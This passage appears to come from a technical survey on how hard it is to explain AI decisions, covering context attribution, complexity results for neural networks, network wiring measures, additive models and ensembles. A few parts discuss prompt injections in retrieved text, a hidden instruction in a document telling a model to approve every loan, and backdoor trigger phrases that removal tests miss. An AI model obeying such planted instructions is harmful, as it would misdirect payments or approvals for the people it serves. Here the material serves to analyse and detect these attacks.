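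Frontier models accept far more than 40 paragraphs. Claude Fable 5.1 has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, of one million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which up to 922,000 can be input. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also have one million, several earlier models have 500,000, and unlisted models have 200,000, or about 500 pages. At that rate, a million tokens is about 2,500 pages. Splitting them into 20 units would make each unit about 125 pages long, while splitting them into 100-token paragraphs would give 10,000 units. As context windows grow, n can stay small only if the units get coarser.

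### Removing a paragraph and rewording it

The count of 2^n assumes that each unit is either present or removed. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token paragraph has 10^500 possible wordings, and grouping the tokens into one unit does not reduce that number.

When each paragraph can take any wording, a set of paragraphs is sufficient exactly when the set of all their tokens is sufficient. Coarse units make explanations shorter, since k tokens lie in at most k paragraphs, but checking those explanations remains coNP-hard.

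Suppose an AI model reads three paragraphs from a supplier and decides whether to pay an invoice. Paragraph A confirms that the invoice matches an order, B states that the supplier's bank details are unchanged, and C describes the delivery. The model pays if some paragraph confirms the match and no paragraph reports new bank details.

| Paragraphs present | Original wording | B reworded to report new bank details |
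|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Pay | Hold |
| A, B | Pay | Hold |
| A, C | Pay | Pay |
| A | Pay | Pay |
| Any set without A | Hold | Hold |

Under removal, eight runs prove that {A} is a sufficient explanation, because the model pays in all four that include A. Under rewording, {A} is not sufficient, because B could be reworded to include new bank details. Adding B to the explanation does not help, because C could be reworded to include them instead, so the only sufficient set is all three paragraphs. The contrastive explanations also differ. Removing a single paragraph stops the payment only if that paragraph is A, but rewording any one of the three can stop it.

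This difference matters for safety because whoever supplies a document chooses its wording. It also limits the retention rules of Rorseth and colleagues, which guarantee only that an answer will stay the same when other documents are removed. If a model reacts to a trigger phrase that is not in the current prompt, no removal test on that prompt will reveal the trigger, however small the units.

A compromise is to give each unit a short list of alternatives. With three versions of each paragraph (original, removed and contradicted), testing every combination takes 531,441 runs for 12 paragraphs and about 3.5 billion for 20. The guarantee then covers only the listed versions. No list can include every version of a free-text paragraph, but the list can be complete for a form with a few fixed options per field, where a small n gives an exact explanation.

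### A few continuous inputs

Some systems have few inputs, but each is a number. A controller might read five sensors, for example. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, determined to what extent having few inputs makes exact analysis feasible for networks of ReLU units.

Their central problem, positivity, is to decide whether any input makes the network's output greater than zero. Suppose the network's answer is "yes" when the output is positive, and we want to explain a "no". To check whether a set of input units is a sufficient explanation, we fix those units at their actual values and test whether the remaining inputs can make the output positive. This is a positivity problem whose input dimension d is the number of free inputs.

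A simple algorithm solves the problem for networks with one hidden layer, which Froese and colleagues call two-layer networks because they count the output layer. Each hidden unit switches on at a flat boundary in input space. With d input dimensions and w hidden units, these boundaries create at most about w^d regions, and the output is linear within each one. Linear programming finds the largest output in a region in polynomial time. Checking every region therefore takes time w^d times a polynomial, which puts the problem in XP.

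A network with 1,000 hidden units can have up to 500,501 regions with two inputs, about 8 × 10^12 with five and 3 × 10^41 with twenty. If the twenty inputs were all yes-or-no, about a million runs would cover every combination, however many hidden units the network had.

Froese and colleagues prove that positivity is W[1]-hard in d, so unless FPT = W[1] the exponent must grow with d. The proof starts from a version of Clique in which every node has one of k colours and the clique must contain one node of each colour. The network has one input per colour. Each node has a whole-number label, and the labels form a Sidon set, so no two pairs have the same sum. For each colour, some hidden units produce a narrow spike of height 1 at every label of that colour. For each pair of colours, others produce a spike of height 1 wherever the two inputs have the same sum as the labels of two connected nodes.

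For example, suppose the red nodes are labelled 1 and 2, the blue nodes are labelled 4 and 8, and the only connection is between 2 and 4. The input (2, 4) scores 1 for red, 1 for blue and 1 for the pair, because 2 + 4 = 6 is the sum for a connected pair. The input (1, 4) scores only 2, because no connected pair has the sum 5. In general, some input scores k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph has the required clique, and otherwise every input scores at least 1 less. Subtracting a suitable constant makes the output positive for some input exactly when there is a clique. An FPT algorithm in d would therefore give an FPT algorithm for Clique.

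Each hidden unit in this construction has only a few nonzero weights of moderate size, so the problem remains hard even when weights are sparse or small. Approximating the network's maximum output within any factor is also W[1]-hard.

The construction works because each continuous input can select a node from an arbitrarily long list, while a yes-or-no input can only select between two options. An extended version of the paper, dated September 2026, shows that successive layers can extract the digits of a single number one after another, so a deeper network can use one input to encode k separate choices. With no limit on depth, positivity is NP-hard even for a single input (d = 1). The number of inputs is thus a useful parameter only when each input has few possible values.

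Froese and colleagues also concluded that going through the regions was essentially optimal. They showed that no algorithm could solve positivity in time f(d) · N^(o(d)), where N is the length of the network's description, and gave similar bounds in terms of depth. These lower bounds have lost their support because they assumed ETH. The region algorithm and the W[1]- and NP-hardness results do not depend on that assumption.

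A running time of about w^(√d) is therefore conceivable again. With w = 1,000 hidden units and d = 20 inputs, that would be a large but feasible 3 × 10^13 steps or so. The k × k Clique Hypothesis would restore the old bound, because d grows only linearly with k in the reduction.

Some restricted architectures are easier to analyse, such as input-convex networks, in which all weights after the first layer are nonnegative. Froese and colleagues show that one can compute such a network's Lipschitz constant, the greatest rate at which its output can change as its input changes, in polynomial time or in 2^d times a polynomial, depending on how one measures distance between inputs. Language models are not input-convex.

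### Estimating influence with fewer runs

For long prompts, researchers usually give up the guarantee and estimate how much each unit influenced the response. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) named this task context attribution in *ContextCite* and mostly used sentences as units. Their method removes a random selection of sentences, about half on average, and records how probable the model's original response is without them. It repeats this 32 to 256 times, then uses LASSO to fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds of the response based on which sentences were kept. LASSO sets most coefficients to zero, and the remaining ones serve as scores.

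A few dozen runs can be enough to identify the sentences that matter, because there are few of them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of at least two, and usually found only a handful, even in long contexts. One of their examples has 98 sentences. A full table covering every combination of those sentences would need 3 × 10^29 runs, but 32 runs were enough to identify the two that mattered most.

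With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or outperformed methods based on attention, gradients and text similarity on three datasets of questions and summaries. In tests on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker places in retrieved text, it ranked the injected text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is useful for investigating a suspicious response, although the tests covered only attacks that had succeeded.

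The simplest alternative is leave-one-out attribution, which removes each unit in turn and takes n runs. It fails when two sentences carry the same information, because removing either one changes nothing. ContextCite can detect both, since about half of its random runs lack the other sentence. But if a response depends on ten sentences all being present, a random run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of including all ten, and 32 runs have about a 3% chance of doing so even once. Leave-one-out finds all ten in its n runs. Neither method can replace the full table when we do not know how the units interact.

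Later work has reduced the number of runs or the computation each one takes. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up leave-one-out by scoring large blocks before their parts and by using a smaller model as a stand-in, though smaller stand-ins give scores less faithful to the original model. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) choose each removal based on earlier results, so more runs go to the segments that seem influential. They report up to 30% fewer runs than existing methods at equal or better quality.

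*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest theoretical result. Its algorithm estimates all n leave-one-out values to an error proportional to ε, using on the order of √(log(1/ε))/ε model evaluations, regardless of n. For ε = 0.01, that is about 200 times an unspecified constant, even for a million tokens, though each evaluation takes more compute than an ordinary run.

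The algorithm gives each token a masking level from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully masked) instead of removing it outright. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate a network's gradients, gives the first-order effects of all n masking levels at once. To estimate the higher-order effects, the algorithm changes all the levels together in random directions. It then calculates exact values for only the tokens whose estimates seem least certain, which number on the order of 1/ε.

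The error bound requires the model to be "stable", meaning that the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough. Liaw and colleagues found a decay consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, which is about a thousandth the size of a trillion-weight model. They also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can handle all stable functions with substantially fewer evaluations. If someone confirms that frontier models are stable, stability could matter as much as any count of units. Even then, the result covers only the removal of one token, or one group chosen in advance, not every combination.

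### How accurate the scores are

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared four methods by how their top-ranked segments affected answer accuracy. It measured how much of the accuracy gained from the full context remained when a model saw only those segments, and how much was lost when they were removed. These measures are approximate, average versions of sufficient and contrastive explanation. The results below are for the top three segments with Llama 3 8B, where 1 is the entire gain.

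| Method | Gain kept with only the top three | Gain lost without the top three |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| TracLLM | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| AttriBoT | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| TokenShapley | 0.30 | 0.06 |

TracLLM searches long contexts for influential segments and scores each one by the effect of removing it. *TokenShapley* (2025) works with single tokens, the finest units. It uses similarity to stored examples to estimate each token's Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all subsets of the other tokens. Its low scores here may partly reflect the conversion from tokens to segments.

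Trinh and colleagues also compared each method's rankings before and after fine-tuning the model on information that appears in the context. Agreement was only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a model already knows a fact, removing the paragraph that states it may change nothing, so the paragraph gets a low score even though it supports the answer. The score correctly measures the effect of removal, but the model might still have followed the paragraph if it had stated something false, and only rewording the paragraph would show this.

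ContextCite can understate how much a reasoning model's answer depends on the prompt, because it keeps the text generated before a statement when attributing that statement. If the model copies a number from the prompt into its reasoning and then uses it in the answer, removing the number from the prompt may have little effect on the answer, because the reasoning still contains it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by recording the influence of every token on each later generated token and adding up the influence along all paths from the prompt to the answer.

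### Triggers inside a coarse unit

An explanation that names a 125-page unit is not very informative, since the cause may be a single phrase that is easy to overlook. Successive refinement can narrow it down by splitting the responsible unit into smaller ones and repeating the test. If one phrase in a million tokens caused the decision, about 20 halvings will isolate it. At two runs per halving, this takes 40 runs and costs at most $400 at Fable 5.1's input price.

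Refinement takes more runs when several phrases in different places matter. If we keep up to k blocks at each level, split each one in two and try every combination of the 2k halves, each level takes up to 4^k runs. Over 20 levels, that is about 20,000 runs for k = 5 and 21 million for k = 10. This run count fits an FPT bound in k, but finding a smallest contrastive explanation is W[2]-hard, so refinement cannot always find one unless FPT = W[2].

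Searching for an explanation by paragraph and then by sentence can miss the smallest one by refining the wrong paragraph. Suppose a model approves a loan if the documents state the applicant's income and confirm their identity. One paragraph repeats the income in 100 sentences, and two other paragraphs each confirm the identity once. At paragraph level, the smallest change that stops the approval is to remove the income paragraph. Refining that paragraph into sentences gives a 100-sentence explanation, which is subset-minimal even though removing the two identity sentences would have been enough.

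A more serious failure occurs when the parts of a unit cancel each other. For example, a paragraph might contain a hidden instruction to approve every loan, followed by a sentence restricting the instruction to test cases. Removing the whole paragraph changes nothing, so refinement never splits it into smaller units. But removing only the restriction would make the model approve every loan. We can rule out such cases only by splitting every unit, including those that appear irrelevant.

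Suppose we divide a million-token input into 20 units, split one of those into 20 smaller units, and continue down to single tokens. Building a full table at each level takes about 4 million runs, which would cost tens of millions of dollars at the input prices above. Splitting every unit at every level takes about 9 billion runs and still leaves out most combinations of parts from different units.

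## Network width, depth and wiring

Lookup tables and refinement use only the model's outputs. An algorithm that also uses the weights and wiring could save work if the network consists of parts that interact through few connections. Suppose a single wire runs from the first half of a circuit to the second. For the first half, the algorithm only has to determine whether the wire can carry a 0 and whether it can carry a 1, however many inputs that half has.

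### Two measures of wiring

Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. To calculate it, we put the graph's nodes into overlapping groups, called bags, and arrange the bags in a tree. The two ends of each connection must appear together in at least one bag, and the bags that contain any given node must form a connected part of the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth is the smallest width of any arrangement.

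The chain a–b–c–d has treewidth 1, with bags {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}. Joining d back to a makes a ring of treewidth 2, with bags {a, b, c} and {a, c, d}. If every one of n nodes connects to every other, some bag must contain them all, so the treewidth is n − 1. A dense neural network layer, which connects each of d units to each of d units in the next layer, has treewidth d. One bag for each unit in the next layer, containing that unit and all the units in the first, gives this width, and no other choice of bags gives a smaller one.

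Rank-width can stay small when the wiring is dense but regular. To define it, we place the graph's nodes at the tips of a tree in which three branches meet at every junction. Cutting any branch splits the nodes into two groups. For each cut, we write a table with a row for each node in one group, a column for each node in the other, a 1 wherever two nodes connect, and a 0 elsewhere. The rank of the table is the smallest number of rows from which we can build all the others by addition, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The width of the tree is the largest rank among its tables, and the rank-width of the graph is the smallest width that any such tree achieves.

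A ring of five nodes has rank-width 2, because every such tree has a branch that separates two nodes from the other three, and the table for any such split has rank 2. For the dense layer, the tree can place the left-hand units one after another along a single long path, followed by the right-hand units. Every cut then gives a table whose nonzero rows are all identical, so the rank-width is 1 for any d. Ordyniak and colleagues use the fact that a graph of treewidth t has rank-width at most 3 · 2^(t−1). The dense layer shows that rank-width gives no such bound on treewidth.

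### A theorem for circuits

The strongest positive result of Ordyniak and colleagues concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuits may also contain majority gates, each of which outputs 1 when at least some threshold number of its inputs are 1. When the number of majority gates is bounded by a constant, four problems are FPT in the circuit's rank-width. Two are finding a smallest sufficient explanation and a smallest contrastive explanation of a given decision. The other two are finding a smallest global explanation that forces a given class and a smallest one that rules it out.

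The proof expresses "S is an explanation" as a logical formula of fixed length. It represents each assignment of values by the set of gates and inputs that have the value 1. Such a set is consistent if it contains an AND gate exactly when it contains all of that gate's inputs, and similarly for the other kinds of gate. S is contrastive if there are two consistent sets, one matching the original input and the other matching that input with every unit in S flipped, and only one of them contains the output gate. S is sufficient if every consistent set that agrees with the original input on S gives the original output.

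An algorithm can evaluate such a formula by working through a decomposition of the circuit. The mail filter s ∨ (l ∧ p) has an AND gate a = l ∧ p and an output gate o = s ∨ a. Once the algorithm has processed l and p, it needs to keep only the possible values of a. To test {s}, it fixes s = 1 and leaves l and p free, so a can be 0 or 1, but the output is 1 either way. To test {l}, it leaves p and s free, so a and s can both be 0, which makes the output 0.

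In a circuit of treewidth t, a bag contains at most t + 1 gates, which have up to 2^(t+1) combinations of values. To check one proposed set S, the algorithm only has to track which of these combinations can occur. Finding a smallest sufficient set takes more computation, because different partial choices of S can allow different lists of combinations, and there are up to 2^(2^(t+1)) such lists. At t = 5, there can be about 2 × 10^19 lists.

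For circuits without majority gates, the theorem follows from a result of Courcelle, Makowsky and Rotics. That result covers every formula in the logic and is stated for clique-width, which is bounded on the same classes of graphs as rank-width. *A logic-based algorithmic meta-theorem for mim-width* (Bergougnoux, Dreier and Jaffke, 2022) points out that the running time of this general method depends on the width through a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the length of the formula. The theorem therefore establishes fixed-parameter tractability (FPT) but does not give a practical algorithm.

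For circuits with majority gates, Ordyniak and colleagues use a theorem by Bergougnoux and colleagues about a logic that can also compare the size of a set with a number. If the formula refers only to direct neighbours, the running time for rank-width w is 2^(O(w²)) · n³, multiplied by a polynomial in each number that appears in a size comparison. Each majority gate adds a comparison with its threshold, so the power of n rises with the number of these gates, which is why c has to be constant.

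This step has a gap for three of the four problems. The logic of Bergougnoux and colleagues extends formulas that use only "there exists" for sets. The formula for contrastive explanations has this form, but those for sufficient and global explanations also use "for every A", which the cited theorem does not cover. The gap matters only for majority gates with many inputs, since AND and OR gates can replace those with few inputs. For circuits with large majority gates, only the contrastive result clearly follows.

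### Dense layers

The treewidth t of a neural network is far too large for these algorithms. If two adjacent dense layers have 7,168 units each, a factor of 2^t is about 10^2158. Even 2^(√t), which grows much more slowly, is about 3 × 10^25.

Rank-width stays at 1 even for a whole stack of dense layers, but the theorem allows only a constant number of majority gates, and every neuron acts as a majority gate. Neurons also weight their inputs differently, whereas a majority gate counts them all equally.

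No stronger theorem could fix this, because explanation is already hard for neural networks of rank-width 1. A network can encode a 3-SAT formula with one hidden unit per clause, each reading at most three inputs. Connecting each hidden unit to all the other inputs, with weights too small to change any decision, makes the layers fully dense and lowers the rank-width to 1, but the network still encodes the same formula. Rank-width depends only on which connections exist, and in a dense network that reveals nothing about what the network computes.

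### Width, residual connections and attention in current models

Current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width, and update that vector in one layer after another. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 96 layers and a width of 12,288. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. DeepSeek-V3, from later that year, has more weights (671 billion) but only 61 layers and a width of 7,168. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026 with about a trillion weights, has the same width and number of layers as DeepSeek-V3.

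In these models, width did not keep growing with the total number of weights, because the newer models put most of their weights into subnetworks called experts, and only a few experts process each token. Width might therefore stay stable as models grow. But it is in the thousands, and an algorithm that takes 2^d steps for a network of width d is practical only when d is below about 50.

Transformers also have residual connections, which carry each number in the vector past a layer unchanged so that the layer only adds to it. These connections have little effect on treewidth. In a typical feed-forward block with d inputs, 4d hidden units and d outputs, every hidden unit connects to all 2d inputs and outputs, which gives a treewidth of 2d. The bags that achieve this width each contain all the inputs and outputs, so they already cover the residual connections. Residual connections affect rank-width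 more, because each one joins a unit only to its counterpart in the next layer, which breaks the regularity that kept rank-width at 1. Rank-width then grows with the number of layers, as long as there are fewer layers than units per layer.

Attention makes treewidth grow with the length of the prompt. In a layer with full attention, each token's vector depends on the vectors of all earlier tokens. If we merge all the units for each token into a single node, every node connects to every other. Merging connected nodes never increases treewidth, so the full network's treewidth is at least n − 1 for a prompt of n tokens. For 100,000 tokens, that is at least 99,999. One layer with full attention is enough, even if the other layers attend only to nearby tokens.

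Training a network with mostly zero weights removes connections but does not guarantee small treewidth. In a random graph where every node has just three connections, treewidth typically grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

### Why narrow networks can still be hard

A network with four units per layer has a treewidth of at most 7, because each bag in a tree decomposition need only contain two consecutive layers. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, show that such networks are still hard to analyse. For ReLU networks of width 4, with any number of layers and a single input between 0 and 1, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input makes the output meet a given condition, and coNP-complete to decide whether every input does. If the condition defines the network's decision, the second problem is equivalent to deciding whether the empty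 set is a sufficient explanation.

Froese and colleagues had already shown that a deep network can read many choices from the digits of one number. Bournez and colleagues do this with only four units per layer. They write an assignment of true and false values to the variables of a 3-SAT formula as a number in base 4, using the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment true, false, true becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 0.453125. A number that starts with the digit 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and one that starts with 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it needs the gap between these ranges to change its output from one answer to the other. Successive layers extract the digits and check the formula's clauses, storing the remaining digits in one number and the results in another.

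An arbitrary input might not be a valid code, and the network has to detect this. Bournez and colleagues built a component two units wide that, after n repetitions, outputs zero only near valid codes. One extra unit in each layer carries this error signal to the end, which brings the width to 4. At width 1, the same question can be answered in polynomial time because the network can compute only a monotone function with few linear pieces. The question remains open at widths 2 and 3 for arbitrary inputs.

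*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) applies a single network of width 4 repeatedly. Such a network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so no algorithm can decide in general what the network will eventually do if the number of repetitions is unlimited.

These constructions depend on storing arbitrarily many bits in a single number, whereas each wire in a Boolean circuit carries one bit. If a network rounds every value to b bits, a layer of w units has at most 2^(bw) states, and an algorithm can track which states are possible at each layer. Four units with 16-bit values have at most 2^64 states, or about 2 × 10^19, but for 7,168 such units the limit is a number with 34,525 digits. Rounding therefore makes width a usable parameter in theory, but only for networks far narrower than current models.

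*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) analyses binarized networks, in which every weight and every unit's output is −1 or +1. Computing exact SHAP values, the Shapley values of the inputs, takes polynomial time when the width is bounded, but remains hard when only the depth is held constant. If the width is bounded and each neuron also needs only a bounded number of matching inputs to switch on, the computation is efficient for arbitrarily large networks.

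Suppose we read the inputs one at a time and keep a count for each neuron in the first layer. With n inputs and w neurons, the counts have up to (n + 1)^w combinations, which is an XP bound. The second condition helps because if every neuron switches on after R matching inputs, counting can stop at R, leaving only (R + 1)^w combinations. For 1,000 inputs and four neurons, a limit of R = 5 reduces the number from about 10^12 to 1,296.

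### What depth adds

Most hardness results for neural networks hold at a small fixed number of layers, so they do not show whether greater depth makes explanation harder. Barceló and colleagues addressed this question for smallest contrastive explanations by comparing networks with W(Maj), a hierarchy of parameterized classes whose levels correspond to the depth of circuits made only of majority gates. They assumed that the number of digits in each weight is at most logarithmic in the number of neurons.

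For every t ≥ 1, they prove that the problem for networks with 3t + 3 layers is hard for level t of the hierarchy and belongs to level 3t + 7. The problem for 6 layers (t = 1) therefore belongs to level 10, while the problem for 36 layers (t = 11) is hard for level 11. If all the levels are different, the problem is strictly harder for 36 layers than for 6, and in general for 9t + 27 layers than for 3t + 3.

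The explanation problem is W[2]-hard even with one hidden layer, so making a network shallower does not put the problem in FPT unless FPT = W[2]. The result also does not separate networks of similar depth. The shallowest networks it proves harder than 12-layer ones have 54 layers, and these are simple perceptron layers, each of which does much less than a transformer layer. A higher level in the hierarchy does not imply a specific increase in running time. Exhaustive search over small sets of units needs the same number of model runs at any depth, and only the computation per run changes. Generated reasoning adds sequential steps, which effectively deepen the computation.

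### Merging similar neurons

Explaining a particular decision may not require all of a network's neurons, even if the network is too wide to analyse in full. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* uses this to speed up the search for provably sufficient sets of pixels. For a given set of inputs, many neurons may behave almost identically, for example because they all output values close to 1. The method merges these neurons and replaces their contribution with an interval that is certain to contain it. The reduced network outputs a range for each class.

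If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is at least as high as the highest possible score for every other class, the pixels are sufficient for both the reduced network and the original. If the ranges overlap, the method constructs an input that might change the decision and runs the original network on it. If the decision changes, the pixel under test must stay in the explanation. Otherwise the overlap may come from the merging, so the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. It starts with 10% of the neurons and adds 10% at each step, up to the full network if necessary. The final explanation is the same subset-minimal one that a search on the original network would find.

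| Images | Approximate number of weights | Time with original network | Time with merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 400,000 | 208 s | 122 s |
| Small photographs | 4.2 million | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| Traffic signs | 600,000 | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

Merging made the search 1.6 to 2.3 times as fast and gave smaller explanations when time ran out. After 100 seconds, explanations for the digits averaged 204 of 784 pixels, compared with 409 for the standard search. Two popular sampling methods, Anchors and SIS, produced sufficient sets for at most 25% of the images in each of the three collections.

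These guarantees are weaker than full sufficiency because they cover only changes of up to 0.01 to the pixels outside the explanation, or 0.001 for the photographs. Such small changes probably make merging easier, since they keep each neuron's output within a narrow range. A trillion-weight model is more than 200,000 times as large as the largest of these networks, and a twofold speedup does little to close that gap. The approach still depends on verification tools, which cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

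### Networks that add up separate parts

Designers can also restrict the wiring from the start. In a neural additive model, a separate small network processes each input, and the model adds their outputs to a constant: f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). For a yes-or-no decision, the answer is yes if the total is at least zero. The networks interact only through this sum, so the effect of changing one input on the total does not depend on the other inputs.

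Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use this independence to find smallest sufficient explanations. For a yes decision, they work out how far each input could lower the total if its value changed within an allowed range. They then free as many inputs as they can, starting with those that could lower the total least. The inputs that must stay fixed form a smallest explanation.

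Suppose the total is 4.5 and the possible drops from freeing each of four inputs are 1, 2, 4 and 6. Freeing the first two inputs can lower the total by at most 3, which leaves it positive, but freeing the third as well could lower it by 7. The inputs with drops of 4 and 6 therefore form a smallest sufficient explanation. An ordinary one-pass search might free the input with a drop of 4 first. That could leave only 0.5, so no other input can be freed, and the three remaining inputs form a subset-minimal explanation.

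The sorting method for a perceptron also works here, but each drop has to be found by minimising a small neural network. Bassan and colleagues use a verification tool to narrow down each minimum until they can put the drops in order, and they can do this for all the inputs in parallel. A binary search then takes about log₂ n queries about the whole model to find how many inputs to free. For a general network, finding a smallest explanation can take exponentially many queries, and even a subset-minimal one takes n.

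They tested the method on three standard datasets, one medical and two about credit. The comparison below is with a one-pass search that starts with the inputs the model is least sensitive to.

| Dataset | Smallest explanation: average size, time | One-pass search: average size, time |
|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 inputs, 36 s | 16.3 inputs, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 inputs, 133 s | 3.8 inputs, 408 s |
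| FICO HELOC | 5.6 inputs, 318 s | 9.5 inputs, 250 s |

On FICO HELOC, the new method was slower but found much smaller explanations. Replacing each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples cut the time on the two credit datasets to 5–7 seconds. However, the verification tool could confirm only 31% of the resulting sets on Credit and 25% on FICO HELOC as sufficient, because sampling can miss a narrow dip in one of the component functions.

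An additive model can still be hard to explain if its individual components are hard to analyse. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that the smallest sufficient and contrastive explanations can be found in polynomial time when each input has a fixed number of possible values, because each component can be evaluated on all of them. For neural additive models, both problems are hard when the inputs are continuous or are whole numbers from a large range. This is consistent with the result of Bournez and colleagues that a network with a single real input can be hard to analyse. If the components are cubic splines, which are smooth curves made of simple polynomial pieces, the explanations can be found in polynomial time even for continuous inputs.

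The main limitation of additive models is that they cannot represent many interactions between inputs. For example, an additive model that answers yes when its total is at least zero cannot detect when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Its totals for (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same sum as its totals for (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the first two totals would have to be at least zero and the last two negative. For the same reason, it cannot check whether two inputs match. A language model that added up separate scores for individual tokens could not take account of word order or context.

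Additive structure is more plausible for coarse units. A system could use a frontier model to score each of 20 documents separately and then add up the scores. If explanations are tested by removing documents, finding a smallest explanation would take only one run per document and a sort, instead of the roughly one million runs needed for a full table. Each run could use the model's full ability to interpret a document, but the system could not detect contradictions between documents.

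## Ensemble size and mixtures of experts

Simple models can be combined by adding up their scores or by voting. In a majority-vote ensemble, every member classifies the input, and the ensemble outputs the class that more than half of the members chose. A random forest, for example, is an ensemble of decision trees. A decision tree is fairly easy to explain, so we might hope that an ensemble stays easy to explain if it has few trees or if all its trees are small.

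### Voting decision trees

Ordyniak and colleagues proved what happens when each of these quantities is small, and when both are.

| What stays small | Subset-minimal sufficient explanation | Smallest contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trees | XP, but not FPT unless FPT = W[1] | XP, but not FPT unless FPT = W[1] |
| Size of each tree | coNP-hard, even with two tests per tree | NP-hard, even with two tests per tree |
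| Both | FPT | FPT |

As with other models, the hardness results come from the problem of deciding whether the ensemble gives the same answer for every input. Any method for explaining the ensemble's decisions would also solve this problem.

Suppose there are s trees with at most m leaves each. Every input leads to one leaf in each tree, so we can list all combinations of leaves, discard those whose paths contradict each other, and count the votes in each of the rest. There are at most m^s combinations, which is an XP bound. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each have up to 10^9 combinations, and ten such trees have up to 10^30. To find explanations, Ordyniak and colleagues attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. This produces one large tree that always agrees with the ensemble, so they can use the fast algorithms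 for single trees.

The exponent has to grow with the number of trees because a few large trees can encode Clique. Suppose we are looking for a clique with one node from each of four colours. For each of the six pairs of colours, we build a tree that votes yes only if the input selects exactly one node of each of its two colours and those nodes are connected. We then add five trees that always vote no. A majority of the eleven trees is six, so the ensemble can answer yes only if all six pair trees vote yes, which requires the graph to have the clique.

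Many small trees can encode the same problem. A tree with two tests can vote no whenever the input selects two particular unconnected nodes. The construction uses many copies of such trees, a small tree per node that votes yes if the input selects it, and enough constant trees to set the threshold. The ensemble then outputs yes exactly when the selected nodes form the required clique. Because each tree is simple, the difficulty comes entirely from counting the votes.

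If both quantities are small, the ensemble can test only a few inputs, and we can ignore the others. Ten trees with two tests each involve at most 20 inputs, which have about a million combinations. The theorem also covers trees with any number of leaves, as long as few of the leaves belong to one of the two classes, because the ensemble then becomes a circuit of small rank-width. The circuit's only majority gate has one input per tree, so the gap in the proof for large majority gates does not matter here.

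Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, extended the analysis to weighted votes, which include boosted trees such as XGBoost. They conclude that a few deep trees are computationally easier to explain than many shallow ones. Finding a smallest sufficient explanation is NP-hard even for a single tree, but for a fixed number of trees they can list all the minimal contrastive explanations in polynomial time. A SAT solver can then search for a smallest sufficient explanation, which is a smallest set that shares a unit with every contrastive explanation on the list.

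### Voting linear models

A single linear model, such as the perceptron discussed earlier, is even easier to explain than a single tree. But Bassan and colleagues prove that for an ensemble of just two linear models, checking a sufficient explanation is coNP-complete and finding a smallest contrastive explanation is NP-complete. For an ensemble of five, finding a smallest sufficient explanation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, as hard as for a general neural network.

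The proof for two models uses Subset-Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Take the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14, with one yes-or-no input to select each. The first model votes yes if the selected numbers add up to more than the target, and the second votes yes if they add up to less. Bassan and colleagues count a tied vote as a yes, so the ensemble answers no only when the sum equals the target. No selection adds up to 18, so with that target the ensemble always answers yes. With a target of 17, it answers no when 3 and 14 are selected.

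A tree with m leaves sorts inputs into m groups and gives every input in a group the same vote, which is why listing combinations of leaves works. A linear model generally has no such short list of groups. For example, a linear model can check whether at least half of its n inputs are 1, but a tree needs a number of leaves exponential in n to do the same.

However, Subset-Sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits. Suppose each linear model has 1,000 yes-or-no inputs and whole-number weights from −127 to 127. Each sum then has at most 254,001 values. An algorithm can keep running totals, as with binarized networks. Two models have at most about 6.5 × 10^10 pairs of totals, but ten models could have 10^54 combinations. Low-precision weights therefore make small ensembles of linear models tractable in the XP sense, just as rounding does for very narrow networks.

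### How mixture-of-experts routing works

The closest thing to an ensemble inside a current language model is a mixture-of-experts layer, which replaces the usual feed-forward block with many smaller expert networks. The computation for one token at one layer has four steps.

1. A small trained function, the router, uses the token's vector to calculate a score for each expert. With four experts, the scores might be 2, 1, 0.5 and −1.
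2. The layer selects the k experts with the highest scores. If k = 2, it selects the first two.
3. It converts their scores into positive weights, here about 0.73 and 0.27.
4. It runs the selected experts, multiplies their output vectors by these weights, and adds the results to the token's vector.

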